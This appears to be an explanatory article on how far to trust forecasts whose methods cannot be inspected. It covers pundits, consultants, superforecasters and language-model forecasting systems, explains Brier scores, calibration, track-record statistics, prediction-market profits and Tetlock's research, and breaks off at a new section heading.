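# Trusting forecasts whose methods cannot be inspected, from pundits to language models

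## What is a forecast whose method cannot be inspected?

An opaque forecast is one whose method the user cannot inspect. The method may be a commentator's hunch, a consulting firm's private model or, increasingly, a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which generates text by computing likely continuations of its input. Governments, companies and investors routinely use such forecasts. Few of them could reproduce the forecasts, so they have to decide how much to rely on them without seeing how they were made.

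Suppose a shipping manager must decide by Friday whether to reroute cargo around a port where dockworkers are threatening to strike. She asks four sources for the chance that a strike closes the port before the end of March, and all four answer 30%. A television pundit who has covered labor disputes for decades relies on intuition. A consultant uses a model that the firm will not describe. A superforecaster, someone selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, includes a paragraph of reasons. A language model answers after five minutes with a page of citations. Because the forecasts are identical, any reason to prefer one has to come from something other than the number.

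### Secrecy, unspoken judgment and complexity

The consultant's method exists in writing, and the firm could disclose it but keeps it as a trade secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses a well-known case, COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. Its score ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many of them do not know this. Publishing the method would remove this kind of opacity, but it might embarrass the seller. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet Rudin, who builds and advocates transparent models, reports that three simple rules using only age and number of past crimes predict re-arrest equally well.

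The pundit has no such document to release. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) describes things we know but cannot tell. A cyclist can stay upright without being able to say how, even while holding a wrong theory of balance. Medical students memorize lists of symptoms, but they learn to recognize a disease only by practicing at the bedside. If forecasting a strike is partly this kind of skill, even the pundit cannot fully inspect the method.

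Asking a forecaster for reasons may not reveal what produced the forecast. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which people explained their own judgments. In one, by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions, and their opinions shifted toward what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a judgment mostly supply a plausible theory, sometimes correct, of what would cause such a judgment. The superforecaster's paragraph may therefore be accurate, and it may contain facts that the manager can check, but she cannot tell from reading it whether those facts produced the 30%.

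A method can also be too complex to inspect. Rudin counts any function too complicated for a human to comprehend as a black box, whether or not its owner keeps it secret. A large language model computes each word from billions of stored numbers. Even if its developer published them all, nobody could trace by hand how they produce a forecast of 30% rather than 20%. Publication would still be valuable, because outsiders could run the model and test it.

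The methods behind commercial language-model forecasts are usually both secret and complex. The vendor withholds the instructions, the news sources and often the model's weights, and even full disclosure would not make the computation readable. Research papers also leave out details. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of twelve benchmark papers, some of which omitted the software built around the model. None of the eight papers on agents reported the cost of the computation.

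### Settling and scoring a forecast

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number from 0 to 1 or a percentage. To score one, somebody first has to settle what happened, and "will a strike close the port?" leaves too much room for argument. Does one shut terminal count? Does a closure of six hours? A resolvable question fixes the event, the deadline and the source that will decide: "Will the port authority's daily bulletin report no container ships loaded for 48 consecutive hours before March 31?" Resolution is the settling of the question by those rules once the outcome is known. (Weather scientists also use the word for a forecaster's ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones, which is not the sense meant here.)

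Even a well-posed question tells us little about a single forecast. If the port closes, the 30% was not thereby wrong, since events with a 30% chance do happen. Only a set of forecasts can show quality, and the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities *p* and the outcomes *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

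A lower score is better. Suppose the consultant gave a 90% chance to a strike vote passing, 20% to a canal closing and 60% to a tariff taking effect, and only the first happened.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike vote passes | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Canal closes | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Tariff takes effect | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

The squares add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.137. The tariff forecast accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total, because squaring gives large errors much more weight than small ones.

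In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, the meteorologist Brier (1950) complained that under other scoring systems a forecaster might study the score instead of the weather and announce something other than what he believed. He wanted a score that forecasters could not game. Under his squared-error score, where lower is better, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance and reports 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 100% instead raises the expected score to 0.30, and any other departure from 70% raises it too.

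Whether 0.137 is a good score depends on how hard the questions were. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, but that is easy to beat. For an event that occurs 2% of the time, a forecaster who says 2% every time scores about 0.02, which looks excellent but takes no insight. Weather scientists in the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research therefore separate accuracy from skill, which is accuracy relative to some reference forecast. This reference, or baseline, is an easily obtained forecast, such as the past frequency of the event or the current price in a betting market, that a forecaster must beat to add anything. Brier's illustration used ten rain forecasts, which score roughly 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale (he used a scale twice as long). Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

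A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, when a calibrated forecaster says 30%, the event happens about 30% of the time. Brier also checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

Calibration is easy to understand and advertise, but by itself it proves little. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while a rival says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half the days when the rival says 50%. But the rival only repeats the past frequency, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score distinguishes the two because it adds calibration error to what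 Foster and Hart call refinement, a measure of how mixed the outcomes are among days that received the same forecast. A third forecaster, who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even ones, has some calibration error but a refinement score of zero, because it rains on all of the 75% days and none of the 25% days.

| Forecast on odd (wet) days | Forecast on even (dry) days | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
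|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The badly calibrated forecaster in the bottom row is far more useful than the perfectly calibrated one above it. She sorted the days correctly but gave them the wrong probabilities, which anyone with her record can correct. A constant forecast of 50% can't be improved this way because it doesn't distinguish between days. Foster and Hart also cite a 1998 proof by Foster and Vohra that a mechanical procedure with no knowledge of weather can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. A vendor could therefore have a good calibration chart while knowing nothing about the subject.

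### How a language model becomes a forecaster

A language model on its own contains no information about events after its developer stopped collecting training text, so it is months out of date when someone asks about next month's strike. A forecasting system is the model plus the search tools, prompts and averaging steps used to produce forecasts with it. Engineers call this surrounding software a scaffold.

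The core of a language-model forecasting system is a loop, and *TimeSeek* (2026) describes a typical one. The program loads the question, and the model either requests a web search or indicates that it is ready to answer. The program runs any search and returns the results, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a probability. The instructions can be ordinary. *QuantSightBench* (2026) gives the model the question, some background, the resolution criteria and access to a news archive that returns up to five articles per search. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, adds a note in which the system keeps an updated probability and a summary of the evidence.

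Larger systems also split the question into parts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking a FutureSearch product whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch sells forecasts and had offered the author a trial. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents, copies of the model working on separate sub-questions, with one of them researching air-cleaning technology for homes. After five minutes and $8 it gave 7%, with 212 sources. A competing product, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because all three could share a mistake. Nobody can score the forecasts before 2040, and perhaps not even then, because the country has no routine count of colds, according to FutureSearch's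 own output.

The same system can give two different answers to one question, because language models pick their words partly at random and one run may miss an article that another finds. The standard remedy is to average the forecasts. If two runs produce forecasts of 0% and 100%, their Brier scores average 0.5 whatever happens, while the average forecast of 50% scores 0.25, which is better because lower scores mean smaller errors.

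The investment firm Bridgewater describes its forecasting system in unusual detail in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025). Ten agents research each question independently. When another model read their answers and chose a number, it did worse than a plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. The system therefore uses a supervisor model that runs further searches on points where the answers differ, and replaces the average only when it reports high confidence in the change. A last statistical step moves the result away from 50%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it. The formula turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. On 498 questions from a public test set, a single run scored 0.118 (lower is better), the average of ten 0.114 and the finished system 0.108. These are the firm's own measurements, and the gains from each step are modest.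 Search made a much larger difference on a small set of 64 questions that were still open when the system answered them. The system scored 0.10 with search and 0.36 without, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

Even this report omits the names of the outside search services that the firm compared. And a complete log of searches and drafts would still not show the most important step, how the system got from the evidence to a probability. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) criticizes search-and-read systems in general for gathering evidence, writing a narrative about it, and then giving a probability with no visible calculation connecting it to the narrative. The paper proposes starting with a number from a simple statistical model and recording each later adjustment separately.

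The shipping manager has two possible grounds for trusting any of her four 30% forecasts. The first is past accuracy, which requires that the source has answered many comparable questions, that somebody kept all the answers, and that they beat a simple baseline. The second is the method, if she or someone she relies on can follow how the source reached 30% and judge whether the steps suit this port and this strike. The superforecaster can offer a tournament record. The consultant could offer both a record and a method but hasn't yet. The language model's vendor may have accuracy scores and a log of searches, but no calculation that anyone could follow from start to finish. The pundit has only a reputation. A record can be useful to someone who understands nothing of the method, but it takes time to build and concerns questions other than hers. She could examine a method today, before any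 outcome is known, but a method that looks sensible may still forecast badly.

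## How much can a track record prove?

A track record is a sample of a forecaster's work, and luck can dominate a small sample. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes soccer prediction tournaments among mathematicians at the University of York. MacKay won the first, on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup, with an average score 0.002 better than that of the runner-up, who had copied the bookmakers' odds. By MacKay's rule of thumb, a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster if the margin exceeds 0.02, ten times his own, and he concludes that he probably got lucky.

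MacKay also works out how long luck can hide the difference in skill between a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and a rival whose probabilities are always 10 percentage points off. If every event has a 50% chance, the perfect forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.25 on each question. The rival gets 0.16 when the error points toward the outcome and 0.36 when it points away, which averages 0.26. On each question, chance moves the rival's score 0.1 above or below that average, which is ten times the 0.01 difference between the two forecasters' averages. The rival still has a 16% chance of beating the perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

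### How many questions it takes

The fairest way to compare two forecasters is to score both on the same questions and take the difference between their Brier scores on each one. Let *d* be the true average difference, and let *s* be the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how much they vary from question to question. Over *n* questions, the observed average difference has a standard error of *s*/√*n*, which is the typical size of its chance error.

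By convention, statisticians want a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no real difference, and that detects a real one 80% of the time. To meet the first condition, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To meet the second, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that. So *d* must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

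*n* ≈ (2.8 × *s*/*d*)²

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general version of this formula for comparing language models. (Miller works at Anthropic, which develops them.) The formula needs a value for *s*, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, derive one for a forecaster competing with a prediction market, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. On even-odds questions, *s* equals the gap between the forecast and the market price, and they treat a gap of 15 percentage points as typical.

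| True difference in Brier score | Questions needed if *s* = 0.15 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 70 |
| 0.02 | about 440 |
| 0.01 | about 1,760 |
| 0.005 | about 7,060 |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, who run a public contest for AI forecasters, need only about 350 questions to detect a difference of 0.02, because they test only whether a forecaster is better, not whether it is worse. But 0.02 is a big advantage over a market. A forecaster whose probabilities are always exactly right and differ from the market price by 15 percentage points on every question gains 0.15², or 0.0225. In their simulation, three forecasters that drew on the true probabilities beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005 over about 350 questions, and none of those results was statistically significant.

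Real studies have the same problem. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether deliberation improves language models' forecasts, using 202 questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. With that many questions, the smallest change it could reliably detect was between 0.023 and 0.061, depending on the setup, on a logarithmic score, a common alternative to Brier's. All four measured changes were too small to detect reliably, though one was still statistically significant.

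The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and forecasting questions often aren't. One recession can decide dozens of questions about jobs, prices and elections. In Miller's example, a reading test had 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. A test with that much overlap needs nine times as many questions to be as precise as one with independent questions.

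The 2024 American presidential election is an extreme case of a track record that depends on one outcome. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, scored forecasts of the national race every day for the last month, partly with data that the exchange Kalshi provided. Four prediction markets without tight betting limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while three models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252 (lower is better). This gap is not decisive, because a different winner would have changed every daily score. A forecaster who gave Trump 58% every day would have scored 0.18, but 0.34 if Harris had won. The markets also did better in seven battleground states and nineteen Senate races. Those results add some evidence, but less than 26 independent contests would, because a national swing affects many of them at once.

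### How rare skill is

A track record that luck would rarely produce may still be due to luck if skilled forecasters are rare enough. Suppose that one forecasting vendor in 100 is skilled and gets 70% of even-odds questions right, while the rest get 50%. The shipping manager picks a vendor at random and finds that it got 14 out of 20 right. The chance that this vendor is skilled is only about 5%, even though an unskilled vendor has just a 6% chance of doing at least that well.

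In a group of 10,000 vendors, 100 would be skilled, and about 19 of those would get exactly 14 right. About 366 of the 9,900 unskilled vendors would do the same. So only 19 of the 385 vendors with this record, or about 5%, would be skilled.

The general method is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the initial odds by the strength of the evidence. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the vendor is skilled by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Fourteen right and six wrong give a factor of 1.4¹⁴ × 0.6⁶, or about 5.2, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 5.2 to 99, a chance of about 5%. The same hit rate over 100 answers gives a factor of about 3,700 and raises the chance of skill to 97%.

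| Record | If 1 vendor in 10 is skilled | If 1 in 100 | If 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 37% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 35 of 50 | 87% | 38% | 6% |
| 70 of 100 | 99.8% | 97% | 79% |

The manager rarely knows which column applies to her, and when the record is short, the column matters more than the record. One in 100 may be a reasonable guess, at least for traders. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) examined 13,241 accounts that had bet on the timing of events on Polymarket, another large prediction market. Of these, 7.8%, or about 1,030 accounts, had made timing profits that were significant at the 5% level. If nobody had any skill, luck alone would have produced about 660. The paper estimates that only 1.4% to 3.8% of the accounts were truly skilled at timing, and almost none at predicting whether the event would happen. The share skilled at timing was higher among accounts with longer histories,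 at 7% to 11%.

### Picking winners afterwards

An old swindle shows how a perfect record can be worthless. A tipster writes to 1,024 people, telling half that a stock will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. Each week after that, he writes only to the people who got the correct prediction, again splitting them in half. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing this, so the recipient may gladly pay for an eleventh prediction. But the tipster needed no skill, because his method guaranteed that one of the 1,024 people would see a perfect record.

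This can also happen without a swindler. If 500 vendors with no skill each take a test that luck passes 5% of the time, about 25 will pass. If passing means getting 14 of 20 even-odds questions right, about 29 will. Those 29 can advertise honestly, and the manager may never hear of the other 471. One vendor can produce the same effect alone by trying 50 versions of its system on the same questions and publishing the best score. (Sometimes the record itself is false: Overcoming Bias' *The Trouble With Track Records* reports that someone had edited the history in the main database of stock analysts' picks to flatter favored analysts.)

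A longer test makes a lucky pass much less likely. The chance that even one of the 500 would get 70 of 100 right is about 2%. Testing the winners again on new questions also helps. Only about two of the 29 lucky vendors would pass a second round of 20. *Whether Is Not When* ran a similar check on Polymarket accounts by splitting its data into an earlier and a later half. Of the accounts with significant timing profits in the earlier half, 22.5% also had them in the later half, compared with 9% of other accounts. Early profits were therefore some evidence of later ones, though most of the early winners failed to repeat them.

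Correlated questions make the problem worse, because one surprising event can create many lucky winners at once. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2026) simulated traders to see how often statistical tests mistake luck for skill. When the test treated related events as independent, 12.5% to 39.4% of the traders it identified as skilled were only lucky, compared with under 1% when it accounted for the connections correctly.

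The winner of a large forecasting contest can be far from the most accurate contestant. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions, in which the contestants' typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The most accurate contestants never won, and the most likely winner ranked around 100th in true accuracy. The best contestants gave nearly identical forecasts and got nearly identical scores, so together they had about the same chance of winning as one of them would have had alone. The less accurate contestants' scores varied more, and among so many contestants, a few were lucky enough to have most of their errors point toward what happened.

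Contests still provide some evidence of skill. In Aldous's head-to-head comparisons, a forecaster with errors 5 points smaller than a rival's won about three-quarters of the time. The paradox also depends on the best contestants being close to perfect. When even they were off by 15 points, the winner more often ranked near the top in skill. The simulation also ignores that real contestants read the same news and make similar mistakes. Still, first place in one contest is weak evidence of skill. The forecasting bot from Preseen, the company behind the earlier 8.8% forecast on colds, came third in one season's Metaculus Cup but was in 40th place partway through the next, according to Astral Codex Ten.

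### Easy questions and shared guesses

Vendors advertise hit rates, but we can't judge a hit rate of 95% without knowing how hard the questions were. If a port closes in one week out of 100, someone who always predicts that it will stay open is right 99% of the time, which beats the vendor's 95%. Getting 60% of even-odds questions right is better evidence of skill, because guessing would get only about 50% right.

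Brier scores, where lower is better, have a similar weakness. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a test with 50 even-odds questions and 50 about rare events that each have a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the even-odds questions, and averages 0.125. Another knows nothing about the rare events but scores 0.15 on the even-odds questions, where answering 50% every time would score 0.25, and averages about 0.10. A manager who worries about rare disasters would want the first forecaster, even though the second has the better score.

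When forecasters choose their own questions, they can improve their scores by choosing easy ones. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) corrects for this by comparing each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. It takes the forecast's Brier score, subtracts the average for that question, and divides by the standard deviation. This only works when enough people have answered the same questions, and a consultant may answer questions that only private clients have asked. MacKay thinks there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments on different sets of events.

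A contestant can also rise in a ranking by basing every answer on the same guess. Suppose two parties are equally likely to win an upcoming election, and contestants must forecast whether each of several hundred policies will pass next year. Each policy has a two-thirds chance of passing if party A wins and a one-third chance if party B wins, so the honest forecast is 50% for every policy. But one contestant assumes that A will win and answers 67% every time, while another assumes that B will win and answers 33%.

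| Forecast for every policy | Brier score if A wins | Brier score if B wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 33% | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but almost never comes first, because one of the two gamblers wins whichever way the election goes. (This adapts a coin-flipping example by Paleka and colleagues.) Adding more questions doesn't help, because they all depend on the same election. Although the Brier score rewards honesty in forecasters who want a good score, those who only want first place have a reason to gamble. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who described arranging the answers "to maximize my probability of winning." They recommend testing forecasters in several separate periods, so that one lucky guess can't decide the whole record.

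### Trading profit as a record

Trading profits seem to avoid some of these problems. The market price serves as a baseline, so a trader gains little by betting on what everyone already expects, and the risk of losing money discourages bluffing. According to a July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Preseen's founder said the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. However, the founder has a forecasting product to promote, and the post includes no trading records.

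Even if the story is true, the trader may have been lucky. If every contract trades at a fair price, a trader with no skill has at most a 35 in 2,000,000 chance, about 1 in 57,000, of turning $35 into $2 million. No betting strategy can beat those odds, because it would have to make money on average, which is impossible with fair bets. Fees lower the chance further. But CBS News describes millions of people flocking to prediction markets. If a million of them each started with $35 and gambled as boldly as possible, about 17 could get this rich by luck. Very few people gamble like that, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but we would hear about the winner and not about the others.

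We would learn much more from the sizes of the bets. A trader could turn $35 into more than $2 million by winning 16 all-or-nothing bets in a row at even odds. A trader who instead risked 5% of the current balance on each of 1,000 independent even-odds bets would have to win about 622 of them, and the chance of doing that without skill is less than one in a trillion. Both would report the same profit, but only the second would have strong evidence of skill. The post says that AIs can bet on hundreds of markets every week, which suggests that this record may be closer to the second trader's, but it does not say how many bets this AI made or how large they were.

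Smaller fortunes prove much less. The Currency's *Why almost everyone loses except a few sharks on prediction markets* describes a former line cook who turned about $2,000 into $41,000 on Kalshi, first by betting on snowfall in Detroit and then on sports, using a strategy he had developed with AI's help. The Wall Street Journal reviewed his account records, so his gain is better documented than the founder's, but luck alone could produce a twentyfold gain for as many as one in 20 bold gamblers. On Polymarket, another prediction market, Jia and Sun found that 69% of 1.54 million accounts had lost money and that the top 1% had made 89% of all the gains.

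Even a profit that luck can't explain may not come from accurate forecasts. Gu, Kagan and colleagues, one of whom works at Kalshi's research arm, give an example in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026). An event has a 60% chance of happening, the market price implies 50% and a forecaster says 90%. The forecaster is much less accurate than the market, but buys the contract for 50 cents and makes 10 cents on average. In other examples, forecasters who are more accurate than the market lose money because they bet on the wrong outcomes. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave AI models real money to trade on two exchanges, and over the same four weeks the same models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket.

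Some traders also make money in ways that would not help the shipping manager. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) classed 54,477 trading accounts as skilled, and 44% of the accounts that passed its test for skill on one set of events also passed on another. In published studies, the comparable figure for skilled mutual-fund managers is only about 10%. But the paper's skilled traders include people who react faster to injury news, people who exploit price differences between contracts, and possibly people with secret information. Reading an injury report first doesn't help anyone judge whether dockworkers will strike in March.

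Judging the $2 million would require the complete history of every account the company and its founder used, including deposits, withdrawals and the accounts that failed. The history should show the size and price of each bet, and which bets depended on the same event. If the AI's probabilities were recorded before each trade, one could also score the forecasts separately from the betting. Gu and colleagues published the trading log of a much smaller experiment, in which an AI turned $200 into $361 on Kalshi in 26 days. Readers can see from the log that the 80% gain falls to 24% without the three best and three worst trades, so much of the profit came from a few bets.

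When Astral Codex Ten asked the founder whether the AI could multiply its money by the same amount again, he said no, because it had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and similar AIs were now competing for the rest. If so, the $2 million partly reflects how badly Kalshi's traders had priced some contracts, and a customer who asks the same AI about a port strike can't count on an equally large advantage.

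## How accurate are pundits, experts and superforecasters?

Pundits seldom leave a track record that can be scored, because they rarely state probabilities. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on the context. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades asking experts for probabilities and scoring their accuracy, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

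### Scoring the experts

Tetlock recruited 284 professionals from universities, government and think tanks, and had to promise them anonymity before they would take part. He asked about events up to five years away. His questions in 1988 included whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. According to *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on Jason Collins's blog, a typical question listed three possible outcomes, and the experts rated the chance of each from 0 to 10. Tetlock later put the total at about 29,000 predictions. The bookseller Herder gives 82,000, perhaps by counting each of the three ratings separately.

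Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. He compared them with several baselines. The simplest gave every outcome the same probability, others assumed that recent trends would continue, and the most elaborate were statistical models that predict a quantity from its past values and those of related quantities.

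Every group of experts in Tetlock's book did worse than the rules that extended the recent past, according to the book's main chart, which Kokotajlo (2019) reproduces in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Many experts would have done better by giving every outcome the same probability. The statistical models beat everyone by a wide margin. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book for investors, adds that the experts were about as accurate as well-informed people from other fields, though more accurate than undergraduates, and that they predicted too much change. That habit makes forecasts less accurate when most governments survive the year and most borders stay where they are. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, also on Collins's blog, reports that expertise raised confidence more than accuracy.

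Neither the left nor the right had better forecasters. The clearest difference was in thinking style, which Tetlock described using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and tolerate contradictions. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) gives the correlation between thinking like a fox and good calibration as 0.35, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If both traits follow bell curves, the more foxlike of two randomly chosen experts would be the better calibrated about 61% of the time.

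Foxes also learned more from surprises. Tetlock calculated how far Bayes' rule required the experts to change their minds after an unexpected outcome. Foxes moved 59% of that distance and hedgehogs 19%, according to *Expert Political Judgment*. If the rule required lowering confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have lowered it to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%.

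More famous experts tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33. In the book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock describes a "perversely inverse relationship" between good judgment and the qualities the media prize in pundits, such as tenacity in ideological combat. Fame may make people overconfident, or producers may prefer confident guests; the correlation can't distinguish the two. Either way, the shipping manager has no reason to treat the pundit's airtime as evidence for the 30%.

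Tetlock's experts had little reason to do their best, since they were anonymous and the study had no public winners or losers. In *Judging Judgment* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who builds forecasting models for governments and businesses, also objects to how Tetlock chose them. He argues that Tetlock selected people for knowing many facts, but that turning facts into predictions takes theory and methods. He notes that liberals and conservatives knew the same facts about the Cold War arms race, yet liberals predicted that it could spiral out of control and conservatives predicted that better weapons would keep the peace. He thinks that someone who studies why governments in general loosen or tighten their control may be as good a choice to forecast China's human rights policy as a China specialist. He and Tetlock also disagree about a CIA figure for the accuracy of Bueno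 de Mesquita's models.

Bueno de Mesquita objects that Tetlock's study tested the "generally opaque" methods of individual experts and left open how well a systematic method would do. The success of the statistical models suggests he is right that method matters. But his objection doesn't help pundits, because their qualifications are the kind that Tetlock tested.

### The Good Judgment Project

A test with stronger incentives began in 2011, when five university groups competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the groups, the Good Judgment Project. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. Questions stayed open for a little over three months on average.

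*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of tests. More than 2,200 people started the first year. Those who answered enough questions received $150 regardless of accuracy, but public leaderboards gave them a reason to forecast well.

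The project then randomly assigned people to different conditions. Some received 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to look for comparable past cases and to average several estimates. Some worked alone, and others joined online teams whose members shared news and criticized one another's reasons. Random assignment made it possible to show that training and teamwork caused better forecasts, while Tetlock's earlier study could only show correlations. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over the four years of tournaments.

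After the first year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters, 60 people, in five elite teams. These were the first superforecasters. They did not fall back toward the average, although some experts the project consulted had expected the lucky winners to do so. The table shows average Brier scores from the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month, halved to fit the 0-to-1 scale.

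| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In a team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In a team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Everyone became more accurate as the deadline approached and news ruled out some outcomes. In the first week, untrained people working alone did only a little better than giving equal odds to every outcome, which would have scored about 0.265 over the tournament's questions. The superforecasters' first-week forecasts were about as good as those people's last-week forecasts. Kokotajlo quotes a similar result for all four years, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

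However, few of the questions were about events more than a year away. Kokotajlo reports that political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years out but much less so at five, ten or twenty. A superforecaster's record is therefore a good reason to trust their forecast about a strike before the end of March, but a much weaker reason to trust one about colds in 2040.

### How much of the lead was skill

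About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to Kokotajlo. If the rankings were pure luck, only about 2% would have. But the project had also given them a flattering title and excellent teammates. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of the elite teams shared news and questioned one another more than other forecasters did. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well the same people would have done if the project had left them alone. The fairest comparison in the table is with trained forecasters in ordinary teams, and in the middle weeks the superforecasters' score was still about a third lower. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) concludes that the project partly discovered and partly created its superforecasters.

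Early scores also predicted later ones among the other participants. Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when each person had answered about 15 on average. Over the rest of the two years, the two groups' scores differed by more than half a standard deviation. This is consistent with the calculation that telling two forecasters apart can take hundreds of questions, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out in a group of 100. A short test can therefore separate the groups while misjudging many of the people in them. For individuals, Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations of only 0.37 and 0.44 between leaderboard ranks in successive seasons.

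The project won the tournament, and its best combined forecasts beat those of the other groups by 40%. Much of that advantage came from better statistical methods of combining the forecasts, including moving the average away from 50%. Tetlock and colleagues credit these methods with a 35% gain, and recruitment, training and better working conditions with about 10% each. Selecting top performers also helped. In *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), crowds of top performers beat crowds of other forecasters three times as large.

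The project is best known for beating a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 25% to 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, by the consultancy Arb Research, cautions that the winner was the project's best method of combining forecasts, not a superforecaster working alone. The result therefore doesn't prove that superforecasters know more than intelligence analysts. Tetlock and Mellers also have a commercial interest in the superforecasters' reputation, because they founded the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc. in 2015 (Krueger, *Getting It Righter*). But their evidence is stronger than most vendors' because IARPA chose the questions and rival groups answered them too.

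### Habits that predict accuracy

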